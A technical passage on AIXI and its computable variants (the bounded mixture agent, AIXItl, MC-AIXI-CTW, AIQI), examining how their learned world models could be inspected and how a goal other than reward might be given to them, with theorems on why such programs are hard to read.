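# Reading the internal models of AIXI-like agents and giving them a goal other than reward

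## How AIXI predicts, and where reward enters

AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent with unlimited computing power. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000 as a formal account of general intelligence. It is a reinforcement learning agent, which means that it receives a number called the reward along with its other inputs and acts to collect as much reward as it can over time. AIXI starts with no knowledge of its surroundings. It considers every computer program that might be producing its inputs, gives more weight to shorter programs, and drops those that predict wrongly. It then takes the action with the highest expected reward according to those that remain.

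AI alignment researchers, who work on getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, have used AIXI and its computable relatives as a test case for two problems. One is how to work out what an agent's learned model of the world represents by inspecting it. The other is how to give the agent a goal about the world itself, such as there being many diamonds, instead of reward. Both depend on how the agent predicts and chooses.

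### Programs and their lengths

A Turing machine is a model of a computer, introduced by Alan Turing in the 1930s, that follows a fixed set of rules to read and write symbols on a tape. A universal Turing machine can imitate any other Turing machine once it has read a description of it, much as a laptop runs whatever software its owner installs. That description is a program, which is a string of bits and so has a length.

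Length gives a measure of simplicity. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string $x$ is the length of the shortest program $p$ that makes a chosen universal machine $U$ output $x$:

$$K(x) = \min_p \{\ell(p) : U(p) = x\}$$

A string of a million ones has low complexity, because a short program with a loop prints it. A string of a million coin flips almost certainly has a complexity close to a million bits, because no program much shorter than the string prints it. Switching to another universal machine changes $K$ by at most a constant, roughly the length of an interpreter that lets one machine run the other's programs. No algorithm computes $K$ for every string. One can keep finding shorter programs for a string, but no general method can confirm that the shortest has been found.

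In 1964 Ray Solomonoff used program length to define how an ideal reasoner should predict the next symbol of a sequence. Solomonoff's prior gives every program $p$ of length $\ell(p)$ bits the weight $2^{-\ell(p)}$, so each extra bit halves the weight. The probability that a sequence begins with $x$ is the total weight of the programs whose output begins with $x$. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2007) also describes this as the chance that a universal machine prints something starting with $x$ when it is fed fair coin flips in place of a program. The chance that the flips spell out one particular 10-bit program is $2^{-10}$, which is that program's weight.

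Learning is then an application of Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior weight of each hypothesis by the probability it gave to what happened and rescales the results to add up to one. Each program here either printed the observed symbol or did not, so the rule reduces to crossing programs out. Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, describes the procedure in exactly these terms: remove every machine that fails to write the observed bit, then predict a 1 with probability equal to the share of the remaining weight that writes a 1 next. The survivors keep their relative weights forever, and those depend on length alone. (Noisy worlds fit too. The sum over programs equals, up to a constant factor, a weighted sum over a very broad class of probabilistic hypotheses.)

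The method needs little data to learn, but a lot of computation. Hutter bounds its total error on any sequence that some program generates. The error at each step is the square of 1 minus the probability given to the true next bit, and the sum of these errors over all time is at most $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2$ times the length in bits of the shortest generating program. If that program is 1,000 bits long, the bound is about 347, so the predictor gives the true bit a probability below one half fewer than 1,400 times, even in an endless sequence.

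Program lengths on two universal machines can differ by a large constant, which raises the question of whether program length is the right measure of plausibility. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) answers this by fixing a vantage point, which consists of a universal machine and the information already available there. It proves that, from that vantage point, another predictor can beat Solomonoff induction only to the extent that someone has built information about the data into that predictor beforehand.

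### The action formula

Prediction alone needs no actions. To add them, Hutter models the agent and its environment as two machines that take turns. At step $k$ the agent writes an action $a_k$, and the environment reads it and writes back a percept, which consists of an observation $o_k$ and a reward $r_k$. The actions and percepts so far make up the history. An environment program $q$ is now a program that takes the agent's actions as input and outputs percepts, and AIXI's belief, the universal mixture, is the sum of all such programs with weights $2^{-\ell(q)}$. If $m$ is the last step the agent plans for, AIXI's choice at step $k$ is

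$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[\,r_k+\cdots+r_m\,]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The rightmost sum adds up the weights of all environment programs that, given the actions, output exactly the percepts of the history and then one particular imagined future. The result is the credence AIXI attaches to that future. The square bracket is the reward the agent would collect in that future.

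The alternating maximums and sums on the left of the formula represent planning. The formula takes the maximum over actions because the agent chooses them, and sums over possible percepts, weighted by credence, because the agent does not control which comes next. Since these steps alternate, each later action can depend on the percepts that came before it. The outermost step gives the best current action, and the agent repeats the whole calculation after the next percept.

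A small case shows the arithmetic. Suppose the history has eliminated every program but two, and only one step remains.

| | Program 1 | Program 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 3 bits | 5 bits |
| Prior weight | 1/8 | 1/32 |
| Share of surviving weight | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Reward if the agent takes action A | 1 | 0 |
| Reward if the agent takes action B | 0 | 3 |

Action A has an expected reward of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, and action B has 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, so AIXI takes A. Using the raw weights instead of the shares gives totals of 4/32 and 3/32. A still has the higher total, which is why Hutter can leave the rescaling out of the formula.

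Now suppose the agent acts twice, with the same possible rewards at each step. Whichever action it takes first, it learns from the reward which program is right and can take the better action at the second step. Starting with A gives an expected total reward of 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 2.2, and starting with B gives 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 6 = 2.0. The best plan fixed in advance, A twice, gives only 1.6. The difference of 0.6 between starting with A and following the fixed plan is the value of what the agent learns from the first reward. (Soares's summary in words describes AIXI as comparing fixed sequences of actions, which is a simplification and would make for a weaker agent.) Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, point out that AIXI therefore needs no added bonus for curiosity. It explores only when it expects the information to lead to enough reward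 later.

The theory does not specify the planning limit $m$, and a poor choice can lead the agent to act harmfully. Soares imagines a button that gives a reward of −1 when pressed, +10 a fixed number of steps later, and −100 on the step after that. An agent whose planning window always ends just before the −100 keeps pressing the button.

AIXI is also optimal only in the sense that it maximises expected reward averaged over all computable environments, with simpler ones counting for more. No agent can do best in every environment. Hutter describes two worlds in which the first action leads to either reward 1 at every step or reward 0 at every step, and the action that leads to reward 1 in one world leads to reward 0 in the other. Whatever an agent does first, it gets no reward in one of the two worlds.

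### Inputs, outputs and nothing between

The formula requires only that an environment program take actions as input and output percepts that match the history. In programmers' terms, the programs are typed only at their inputs and outputs, and the theory puts no condition on the steps between. One program that matches the history might simulate a room atom by atom and compute what a camera in the corner would record. Another might manipulate patches of colour by rules that don't involve a room. If both output the same percepts, the only difference between them that matters to AIXI is their length.

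In Hutter's picture, the environment machine has its own work tape, which the agent cannot access. Any representation a program has of the room or of diamonds is on that tape. The action formula has no term for the work tape.

AIXI receives reward as part of its percept, like everything else it observes. Hutter singled reward out for a practical reason, because people would eventually be the agent's environment and would want to dictate to it what is good and what is wrong. An operator might press a reward button whenever the agent has made a diamond. Some environment programs will derive the reward from the diamonds, others from the button, and others from the voltage on a wire. All of them fit a history in which diamond, button press and voltage always occurred together. They predict different rewards if the button is pressed without a diamond, and AIXI then relies on those predictions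 and the programs' weights. Neither the diamond nor the operator's intention appears in the formula. Soares describes this as a limit on the problem AIXI solves, which is to maximise sensory rewards from an environment that can affect the agent only through its senses.

AIXI's formula does what reinforcement learning requires, and for a game with a trustworthy score that may be all anyone wants. Relying on reward becomes a problem when the designers care about something that the reward only indicates. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, start from AIXI's restriction to an external reward signal and extend it to other utility functions, though these still take the history as their input.

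### What AIXI cannot be

No computer, however large, can run AIXI, because evaluating the innermost sum requires knowing every program that outputs the history. If a program has run for a billion steps and printed only half of the history, determining whether it will ever print the rest is a case of the halting problem, which Turing proved no algorithm can solve in general. We can run more programs for longer and add each one's weight when it finishes printing the history, but we can never know how much weight is still missing.

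*On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) considers a weak form of computability, in which a procedure can be interrupted at any time for a provisional answer and eventually settles on the right one, though nobody can tell when it has. No such procedure exists for AIXI as Hutter first defined it with an unlimited planning horizon. One obstacle is that two actions may be exactly tied, and ties are hard to detect. The other is that the original definition of long-run value assumes that interaction goes on forever. Such a procedure does exist if one accepts actions within a small margin of the best and defines value step by step, but it is still far too slow to be practical. The versions that finish in a known time restrict the programs' length and running time.

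The other idealisation is that the agent sits outside the world it acts on. Soares compares the setup to a wall with two slits, one for incoming percepts and one for outgoing actions. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, liken AIXI to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons and does not suppose that the game is computing the player. A real machine is part of the world it acts on. Soares describes a box that gives one prize to an agent that asks and ten to an agent that cracks its code, but destroys all the prizes if its thermometer detects heat from the computation needed to crack it. That heat comes from the agent's thinking and reaches the box without passing through either slit.

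Incomputability makes this worse. AIXI's hypotheses are all computable, but AIXI is not, so no hypothesis describes a world that contains AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that this also excludes worlds containing a second AIXI. Wyeth and Hutter examined the most direct repair, which is to treat the agent's own actions as part of the sequence to be predicted. They proved that the resulting predictor can fail even in a very simple world that returns each action as the next percept. For some sequence of actions, the probability it gives to the whole run of correct percepts goes to zero. Whether an agent planning with this predictor would ever produce such a sequence is an open question. They prefer a version that gives both the agent and its hypotheses access to a special oracle, so that each can model the other, though that agent also requires unlimited computation.

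### Reading, redirecting, and the use of an ideal

The two problems of alignment research each correspond to a part of the formula. Reading the agent means taking the environment programs that carry most of the surviving weight and working out which of the bits stored on their work tapes between percepts, if any, represent the room or the diamonds in a drawer. Redirecting the agent means replacing the bracket of rewards while leaving the prediction and planning unchanged. A replacement that depends only on actions and percepts is easy to write down, since those are already in the formula, but one that depends on the diamonds has to get its input from inside $q$, so it seems to require some reading of the programs first.

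AIXI cannot exist as a physical machine, but the Alignment Forum article *unbounded analysis* uses the history of chess programs to argue that such machines are still worth studying. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no arrangement of gears could play chess. In 1950 Claude Shannon described a program that would play perfectly by searching every line of play, on a computer far too large to build. It took another 47 years for a machine to beat the world champion, but Shannon already understood what kind of work a chess program had to do, which Poe had not. By the same reasoning, if nobody can write a diamond-making program even for an infinitely fast computer, we are missing an idea rather than hardware. AIXI was the first complete specification of a general agent with unlimited computing power, so researchers could identify exactly where in its formula the goal departs from what its designers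 want. Yudkowsky (2015) compares AIXI to the perfect rolling sphere of introductory physics.

The same article acknowledges the method's weaknesses. Nobody can run the code, so mistakes take longer to find, and a simplification may remove the thing that was puzzling. AIXI's assumptions do remove limits on computation and the agent's place in the world, but the question of what the bracket should contain remains. It is less clear how much carries over to the systems companies now train. Genewein and colleagues suggest that training a large network to predict internet-scale data resembles a resource-limited version of AIXI's predictor, and that explicit planning would then have to be added. But they grant that the theory has not been the main driver of modern AI and that a large gap separates the two.

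## The bounded versions and what is inside each

Hutter's work on making AIXI computable produced two different agents, which later writers often treat as one. The bounded mixture agent keeps AIXI's formula but considers only environment programs below a certain length and running time. AIXItl drops the formula and instead searches for programs that choose actions, and at each step it follows the one with the highest guaranteed expected reward. Someone inspecting how these agents represent the world would find a list of hypotheses in the bounded mixture agent but not in AIXItl.

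### A shorter list of environment programs

The bounded mixture goes back to Hutter's original report of 2000, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. It adds up only those environment programs that are at most $l$ bits long and finish within $t$ steps:

$$\xi^{tl}(o_1r_1\ldots o_nr_n\,|\,a_1\ldots a_n)=\sum_{\rho\,:\,\ell(\rho)\le l,\;t(\rho)\le t}2^{-\ell(\rho)}\,\rho(o_1r_1\ldots o_nr_n\,|\,a_1\ldots a_n)$$

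Each $\rho$ is an environment program that outputs a probability for the percepts, so a single program can describe a noisy world. The weights are the same as AIXI's, and the sum becomes AIXI's universal mixture as both limits go to infinity. Replacing the innermost sum of the action formula with this sum gives the bounded mixture agent.

Hutter expects the agent to do well when some program within the limits describes the true environment, at least approximately. This condition holds for many prediction tasks and for minimising a function that takes little computation to evaluate. It may not hold for a game against a strong opponent, who is part of the environment and may be hard to compute, or for the chemistry of biological molecules.

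To choose one action, the agent has to go through every sequence of actions and percepts up to its planning limit and run every program on each. With $|A|$ possible actions, $|E|$ possible percepts and $h$ steps of lookahead, the cost is of order

$$|A|^h\,|E|^h\cdot 2^l\cdot t$$

With four actions, sixteen percepts and ten steps, there are about $1.2 \times 10^{18}$ possible futures, before multiplying by $2^l$ for the number of programs.

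Hutter's main complaint is about the planner that the bounded mixture agent is compared with, rather than the factor $2^l$. This planner knows the true environment program from the start and tries out every future, which takes $|A|^h|E|^h\cdot t$ computation. The result is that the bounded mixture agent can compete with it if given $2^l$ times as much computation. But in chess, a brute-force planner with a reasonable time limit can search only a few moves ahead and plays very badly. Good chess programs skip most lines of play and reuse work from earlier moves, and the result doesn't cover them. Hutter therefore calls the agent "practically useless" even for someone with enough computing power to handle the factor $2^l$.

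It is still the easiest of these agents to inspect. An inspector would find an explicit list of weighted environment programs and could start with the heaviest. The inspector would also know what each program's output means, because the formula requires a prediction of the next observation and reward. The planner is a separate piece of code that adds up the rewards, so reward appears in two known places, the programs' predictions and the planner's sum. But the inspector would have no guide to what a program's intermediate computations mean. Hutter writes that AIXI stores its knowledge "in some form not specified further on the work tape", and limits on length and running time don't change that.

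### AIXItl and its self-rated policies

AIXItl compares whole agents instead of hypotheses. Each agent is a policy program, which takes the history as input and outputs an action. Any software that plays a game or steers a robot can take this form, including software that uses clever search, and it can store information on its work tape between steps. AIXItl runs a very large number of policy programs side by side and outputs the action of the best one. Hutter calls this a "best vote", in contrast to the weighted majority vote used by the bounded mixture agent.

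The difficulty is in defining "best". The ideal measure for a policy program $p$ at step $k$ is the reward it would collect if it controlled the agent from then until the planning limit $m$, summed over environment programs with the usual weights:

$$V_k(p)=\sum_{q\text{ fits the history}}2^{-\ell(q)}\,\big[\,r_k^{pq}+\cdots+r_m^{pq}\,\big]$$

Here $r_i^{pq}$ is the reward at step $i$ when $p$ interacts with the environment program $q$. The sum runs over environment programs of any length and any running time, so no one can compute it. But if rewards are never negative, one can approach it from below, because each environment program that turns out to match the history can only raise the total. Hutter makes use of this. Along with its action, each policy program must output a number $w_k$, its self-rating. Hutter calls $p$ a valid approximation, written $\mathrm{VA}(p)$, if the self-rating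 is never too high:

$$\mathrm{VA}(p):\quad w_k\le V_k(p)\ \text{ for every step } k \text{ and every possible history}$$

A policy program can meet this condition by always giving itself a zero, but then it will hardly ever win the vote.

In the earlier case, two environment programs survived with one step left. Only Program 1 rewarded action A, and only Program 2 rewarded action B. The weighted rewards were 4/32 for A and 3/32 for B, which are also the highest ratings that policy programs choosing A and B can justify giving themselves, so A should win. But Program 1 could be short and still take extremely long to run. If no policy program can establish within its time limit that Program 1 matches the history, then none that chooses A can justify a rating above zero, and AIXItl takes B. Hutter notes that policy programs may be able to avoid this problem, since they can sometimes prove a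 bound on a slow environment program's contribution without running it.

The whole algorithm has nine steps. The first four run only once.

1. Write out every string of $l_P$ bits, read each as a proof in a fixed system of formal logic, and keep each policy program $p$ for which one of the strings correctly proves $\mathrm{VA}(p)$.
2. Discard the policy programs that are longer than $l$ bits.
3. Put a timer on the rest. If one of them fails to produce an action and a self-rating within $t$ steps of computation, stop it and record an arbitrary action with a self-rating of 0.
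4. Set the cycle counter $k$ to 1.
5. Run all the policy programs on the history, letting each continue from where it left off in the previous cycle.
6. Find the one with the highest self-rating $w_k$.
7. Output its action.
8. Receive the next percept.
9. Add 1 to $k$ and go back to step 5.

By Hutter's optimality theorem, the self-rating that AIXItl adopts is, for every history, at least as high as that of any policy program that is at most $l$ bits long, needs at most $t$ steps per cycle, and has a proof of validity no longer than $l_P$ bits. Hutter calls this relation "effectively more or equally intelligent". The theorem follows almost immediately from step 6, and it compares ratings rather than rewards. A rating is a proven lower bound on the reward a program would receive, under AIXI's weighting of possible worlds, if it stayed in control, so a program with a low rating may still receive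 more reward than one with a high rating.

The setup takes time of order $l_P^2\cdot 2^{l_P}$, and each cycle after that takes time of order $2^l\cdot t$. For $l = 100$, which is only about a dozen typed characters, there are about $1.3\times10^{30}$ programs. A computer that could run a billion billion of them to their time limit every second would need some 40,000 years to choose one action. The setup would take far longer, because a proof about a program is usually much longer than the program. If the proofs are 1,000 bits long, there are about $10^{301}$ strings to check. Hutter mentions a related construction that avoids the factor $2^l$ but requires an even longer one-time computation. AIXItl's source code is very short. It contains instructions for the search and the three limits, so its length grows only with the logarithms of those limits, and reading it would reveal nothing about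 what the search finds.

The theorem also leaves out some policy programs that one might want. A program might choose excellent actions but be unable to justify a high rating in time. Or its self-ratings might all be valid, but the shortest proof of that might be longer than $l_P$, or there might be no proof. The programs also have to take over from one another, because AIXItl may obey one in cycle 10 and another in cycle 11. Hutter compares this to taking over someone else's chess game halfway through, which is usually very difficult.

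An inspector who stopped AIXItl mid-run would find an enormous collection of policy programs, their work tapes, and their latest actions and self-ratings. Environment programs appear only in the definition of $V_k(p)$, which is part of the statements that the proofs establish. The winning policy program may contain a detailed model of the room it acts in, or it may be a set of rules for acting and a safe way of calculating a self-rating, with no separate model of anything. Policy programs don't share their work tapes, so an inspector who had understood the winner in cycle 10 might have to start again if a different program won in cycle 11.

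Reward is also harder to locate in AIXItl. The policy programs read past rewards in the history, and the proofs are about future rewards, but the loop that runs in each cycle only compares the programs' self-ratings and never adds up predicted rewards. Giving AIXItl another goal would require rewriting the definition of $V_k(p)$ and searching for new proofs.

According to Hutter, AIXI has to construct short codes for how the environment behaves, while AIXItl has to construct short programs for acting. He suggests that people who interpreted these programs for realistic environments might discover AI methods in them, perhaps even new ones, but calls this "pure speculation at this point".

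Alignment researchers often use the name AIXItl for the other construction, the bounded mixture agent. Yudkowsky defines AIXI-tl as a version of AIXI that considers only hypotheses of length $l$ that run for less than time $t$, and the Alignment Forum article *ontology identification* describes its contents as Turing machines that predict sense inputs. The article's problem, how to find diamonds inside a program that predicts a webcam's output, is therefore about environment programs. It needs restating for Hutter's AIXItl, where the inspector has even less information. As the article points out, we at least know that a predictor's final output represents the webcam's bits. A policy program outputs an action and a rating, and it can compute both without predicting what the webcam will record.

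### MC-AIXI-CTW: counts of zeros and ones

No real computer could run either agent with limits large enough to be interesting. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) describes an agent that runs on an ordinary workstation because it replaces general programs with a much narrower class of models. The agent, MC-AIXI-CTW, is named for its two parts: Monte Carlo planning, which samples possible futures at random, and context tree weighting, which predicts the next bit of a sequence.

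The agent works entirely in bits. In one test problem, where a mouse looks for cheese in a maze, an action takes 2 bits, an observation 4 and a reward 5. Each model is a tree that predicts the next bit from the most recent ones. Starting from the latest bit and working backwards, one follows the matching branches until reaching a leaf, which holds the probability that the next bit is a 1. The agent learns these probabilities by counting. If a certain context has come up before, followed $a$ times by a 0 and $b$ times by a 1, the probability of a 1 this time is

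$$\frac{b+\tfrac12}{a+b+1}$$

With no data, this is one half. After three zeros and a single one it is 1.5/5, or 0.3.

A tree that looks further back can capture more, but it needs more data. The agent averages over all trees up to a maximum depth $D$ instead of choosing one, and a tree whose shape takes $\Gamma$ bits to write down gets the weight $2^{-\Gamma}$. This is AIXI's preference for short programs, applied to trees. Adding up the trees one by one would take time of order $2^{2^D}$. Since the trees overlap so heavily, though, context tree weighting can get the exact average from one large tree, with only about $D$ operations per bit. Each node $n$ of the large tree, other than the leaves, stores the value

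$$P_w^n=\tfrac12\,P_{\text{counts}}^n+\tfrac12\,P_w^{n0}\,P_w^{n1}$$

$P_{\text{counts}}^n$ is the probability of all the bits seen so far in the node's context, computed from the node's own counts. The other term comes from the node's two branches, which divide the same bits by the bit one place further back. Stopping at this node and looking further back get equal prior weight. The agent has a separate large tree for each bit of the percept, so it has nine for the cheese maze. The agent uses its own actions as context but doesn't predict them.

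The agent plans by sampling futures from these trees. In each simulated run, it chooses an action, draws a percept bit by bit, updates the trees as if the percept had really arrived, and repeats these steps until it reaches the planning limit. Then it adds up the rewards and reverses the updates. Over several hundred runs, it tries the actions that look promising more often. As the number of runs grows, its value estimates converge on the values that AIXI's alternating maximums and sums would give for the same model.

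Veness and colleagues tested the agent on eight small problems. On every one, it did at least as well as two earlier general-purpose learners, U-Tree and Active-LZ, and came close to the best possible score when given enough experience and search. To reach that level at noughts and crosses against a random opponent, it needed 500,000 steps of experience and about four seconds of search per move. A poker game with three cards took five million steps.

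In another problem, the agent chooses between two doors, one hiding gold and the other a tiger, and can first listen for a hint that is right 85% of the time. In a harder version, the agent starts seated, can hear the tiger only while seated, and must stand up before opening a door. With the full search it earned an average reward of 3.97 per step there, while a simpler planner with the same kind of learned model earned −0.97. On most of the other problems, the two planners scored about the same. Veness and colleagues think this is because learning an accurate model mattered more in these modest problems than planning several steps ahead.

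Veness and colleagues also tested the agent on a version of Pac-Man with about $10^{60}$ possible states, in which it received only 16 bits per step about nearby walls, food and ghosts. It learned to avoid walls, look for food and run from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill. They thought it unrealistic to expect this version of the agent to cope with real images or sound.

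In one sense the agent's memory is completely readable. It consists of the recent history and pairs of counts, and each pair records how often a particular bit of the percept was 0 and how often it was 1 after a particular sequence of bits. But no entry represents a ghost or the layout of the maze. One step of Pac-Man takes 26 bits and the agent looked back about 96, which is less than four steps. Anything it has learned about the maze must therefore be spread over the counts for short runs of moves, and a ghost it last saw ten moves ago is no longer in the context. In the tiger problem, the nearest thing to a belief that the tiger is on the left is the set of contexts in which recent hints pointed left, together with counts of the reward bits that followed when the agent opened each door. Reward is easy to find because it has its own trees, eight of the 24 in Pac-Man, and the planner turns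 their bits into numbers and adds them up.

### AIQI: predicting the return directly

MC-AIXI-CTW still predicts every observation, which AIQI, the agent Kim and Lee (2026) introduce in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, does not do. AIQI predicts how much reward will follow each available action and takes the action with the highest prediction. It has no environment programs and no planner. Most practical reinforcement learning is model-free in this way, but all the established agents with comparable optimality proofs had been model-based.

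AIQI predicts the return, which is the reward over the next $H$ steps, with later rewards counting for less:

$$R_t=(1-\gamma)\,\big[\,r_t+\gamma\,r_{t+1}+\gamma^2\,r_{t+2}+\cdots+\gamma^{H-1}\,r_{t+H-1}\,\big]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1, and the factor $1-\gamma$ keeps the return in the same range. AIQI rounds the return down to one of $M$ evenly spaced values $z$. It has a weighted mixture $\psi$ of return predictors, and it updates their weights by Bayes' rule, just as AIXI does with environment programs. The score of an action $a$ after a history $h$ is the expected return:

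$$\hat Q(h,a)=\sum_z z\cdot\psi(z\,|\,h,a)$$

With a small probability $\tau$, the agent ignores the scores and acts at random.

The agent knows the return of an action only after collecting $H$ rewards. If $H$ is 12, it can't use the return from one step ago to predict the next one. Kim and Lee therefore insert returns into the history only once every $N$ steps, where $N$ is at least $H$, and rotate through $N$ mixtures so that the current one always has complete returns to learn from.

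Kim and Lee prove that AIQI eventually comes within any chosen margin of the best possible value, if its settings are fine enough and its mixtures contain the correct return predictor. AIXI cannot guarantee this for small margins, because it never acts at random. The condition about the correct predictor is demanding because returns depend on what the agent will do later, which depends on the mixtures themselves. Kim and Lee can meet it for a broad class of environments by giving the predictors access to a special oracle. AIQI in its general form, like AIXI, therefore cannot run on any computer.

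AIQI learns how well an action has turned out given what the agent did next, which is different from learning how the world works. Kim and Lee prove this with a game played in rounds of several moves. A player who makes move 1 every time earns 1 at the end of the round. A player who opens with move 1 and later makes another move earns nothing. Any other opening earns a small fixed reward, say 0.2. Suppose AIQI learns from the record of a player who, after opening with move 1, completes the sequence only one time in ten. In that record, opening with move 1 earned 0.1 on average, so AIQI opens with something else and earns about 0.2 instead of 1. An agent that had learned the rules of the game could work out the winning sequence from the same record. Hutter had proved that AIXI learns to act optimally from another player's record whenever any policy can, but AIQI's guarantee applies only when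 it learns from its own behaviour.

Kim and Lee also built a computable version, AIQI-CTW, which uses context trees to predict the bits of the rounded return. They compared it with MC-AIXI-CTW on the three-card poker game, rock-paper-scissors against a predictable opponent, and a small grid world. AIQI-CTW did better with the same limited computing time because it doesn't have to search. To keep the running time manageable, they cut MC-AIXI-CTW's search on the grid from 500 simulated futures per move to 40. They note that MC-AIXI-CTW can reach optimal play with far more computation, so the comparison is about speed and doesn't show which agent is better in the end.

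An inspector of AIQI would find return predictors, which output only the probabilities of earning various amounts of reward. In AIQI-CTW these again consist of counts. In the general version, a return predictor could be a program that simulates the whole room to work out the return, so AIQI may contain a world model even though it doesn't require one. The inspector couldn't test such a simulation against predicted observations, because the predictor doesn't output any. Self-AIXI, the earlier agent that inspired AIQI, also picks the action with the highest predicted value, but it calculates that value from a model of the world and a model of itself. In AIQI, reward is part of what the agent learns to predict. The discounting, adding and rounding all happen before the learning, so AIQI has no separate planner whose sum of rewards someone could replace.

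### The four designs side by side

Only the bounded mixture agent and MC-AIXI-CTW are bound to contain predictions of observations, which an inspector could compare with what actually happens.

| Design | What an inspector finds | What the parts output | Where reward appears | Can it run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded mixture agent | Weighted environment programs with work tapes in no fixed format | Probabilities of observations and rewards | In each program's predictions and in the planner's sum | In principle, at a cost of order $\lvert A\rvert^h\lvert E\rvert^h\cdot 2^l\cdot t$ per action |
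| AIXItl | Policy programs with separate work tapes, and proofs about their self-ratings | An action and a self-rating | In the history, and in the definition of value that the proofs use | In principle, at a cost of order $2^l\cdot t$ per action after a far longer setup |
| MC-AIXI-CTW | Counts of zeros and ones after each recent context | Probabilities of the next bits of the percept | In its own set of trees and in the planner's sum | Yes, on small problems |
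| AIQI | Weighted return predictors; counts in the AIQI-CTW version | Probabilities of different returns | In the quantity that the agent learns to predict | Only as AIQI-CTW, on small problems |

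## Why the programs inside are hard to read

Anyone who inspected one of these agents in its general form would find programs with no notes on what their stored bits stand for. Four mathematical results give reason to think that reading such programs is hard in principle as well as laborious: Rice's theorem, the incompressibility of shortest programs, Shane Legg's theorem about general predictors, and Manuel Blum's speedup theorem. Cole Wyeth, who works with Hutter on AIXI, combined the last three with the example of deep learning in a 2025 essay, *Glass box learners want to be black box*, and labels the essay "intuitive speculation". The theorems are not in doubt, but none of them is directly about reading programs, so it is less clear what they imply about reading an agent's model of the world.

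### Different insides, same predictions

The argument from Rice's theorem has three premises. First, the designer of an AIXI-like agent fixes the meaning of only a program's inputs and outputs. Second, many programs that work differently inside make the same predictions. Third, no general procedure can determine what a program does from its text. If all three are true, an inspector can't look up what a stored bit means, infer it from the predictions, or fully automate the inspection.

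AIXI's formula includes a program's inputs and outputs but not its work tape. For example, an environment program might use four bits to store which of 16 squares a robot is on. It could number the squares in about 21 trillion different orders. A program that used a scrambled numbering and translated it every time it read or wrote those bits would predict exactly the same percepts. So you can't tell from the predictions whether 0110 means the square by the door.

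AIXI's preference for short programs helps only a little here. An arbitrary numbering takes about 44 bits to write down, so each scrambled program has far less weight than the original. But there are so many scrambled programs that their combined weight is about that of a single program longer than the original by only the translation routine. And the numbering with the shortest description on a universal machine may not seem natural to a person.

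The remaining premise rests on a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951. If some programs have a certain property of behaviour and others lack it, no algorithm can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has that property. For example, a checker that could decide whether any environment program ever outputs a reward of 1 could also be used to decide whether any other program halts. One could write an environment program that first runs the other program to its end and only then outputs a reward of 1, so that it outputs the reward only if the other program halts. The checker would then solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible. A similar construction works for every other such property. Hemaspaandra and Rothe, in *A Second Step Towards Complexity-Theoretic Analogs of Rice's Theorem*, sum up the result by calling programs "completely nontransparent".

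But an inspector may still be able to understand particular programs, even though no general procedure works for all of them. The inspector needs to understand only the few that carry most of the weight, and people often prove things about particular programs. AIXItl depends on such proofs. No algorithm can decide for every policy program whether its self-ratings are ever too high, because that is a question about the program's behaviour. AIXItl therefore discards every program for which it finds no proof that the ratings are never too high. An inspector who arrives after the agent has learned can't discard the difficult programs, and has to read whichever ones carry the most weight.

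Rice's theorem also applies only to a program's behaviour, while the inspector wants to know what is going on inside it. Whether four particular bits record a robot's position isn't a property of behaviour, since two programs can behave identically and differ in this. Hemaspaandra and Rothe warn against applying the theorem to such properties. One of their examples is whether a machine runs for at least seven steps on the input 1776, which anyone can check by running it for seven steps.

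The same point applies to the bounded agents. Every program in the bounded mixture agent finishes within $t$ steps or drops out, so we can answer any question about its behaviour over a fixed number of cycles by trying every possible input. Rice's theorem doesn't rule this out, but the amount of computation is an obstacle because the number of cases multiplies with every extra cycle.

Hemaspaandra and Rothe give some reason to doubt that an inspector could avoid trying every case. They studied circuits, which are finite networks of logic gates, and properties that depend only on how many of a circuit's $2^n$ possible inputs make it output a 1. Extending work by Borchert and Stephan, they proved that every such property, except those that all circuits have or all lack, is at least as hard to decide as a whole class of search problems. Each problem in this class has at most a fixed number of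 solutions, which are quick to check, but nobody knows a fast way to solve all of these problems. The result concerns the worst case, so some circuits may still be easy to analyse.

By contrast, *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2010) shows a limit on how unreadable programs can be made. It remarks that, as any programmer knows, "total unintelligibility is the natural state of computer programs", but proves that no method can rewrite every program so that its text gives away nothing beyond what one could learn by running it. Under a standard assumption of cryptography, there is a family of programs whose original source code one can quickly reconstruct from any efficient program that does the same thing. Someone who can only run the program can't do better than guess at even one particular bit of that source code.

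Barak and colleagues used the same technique to disprove one conjectured version of Rice's theorem for circuits. Their result also disproves the claim that the only useful thing one can do with a program's text is run it. They acknowledge that their programs are somewhat contrived, so the result is not evidence that ordinary programs are easy to read.

### Shortest programs look like noise

AIXI gives the most weight to the shortest program that outputs the history. A short proof shows that no description of that program can be much shorter than the program itself. According to the argument from incompressibility, the program's text therefore contains no patterns for a reader to pick up.

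Let $p$ be the shortest program for the history, and let $q$ be any program that prints the text of $p$. Add to $q$ a fixed instruction, $c$ bits long, to run whatever $q$ has printed. The combined program outputs the history and has length $\ell(q)+c$. Since $p$ is the shortest program that does so, $\ell(q)+c$ is at least $\ell(p)$. This holds for every such $q$, including the shortest, and so

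$$K(p)\ge \ell(p)-c$$

The constant $c$ is the same for every history.

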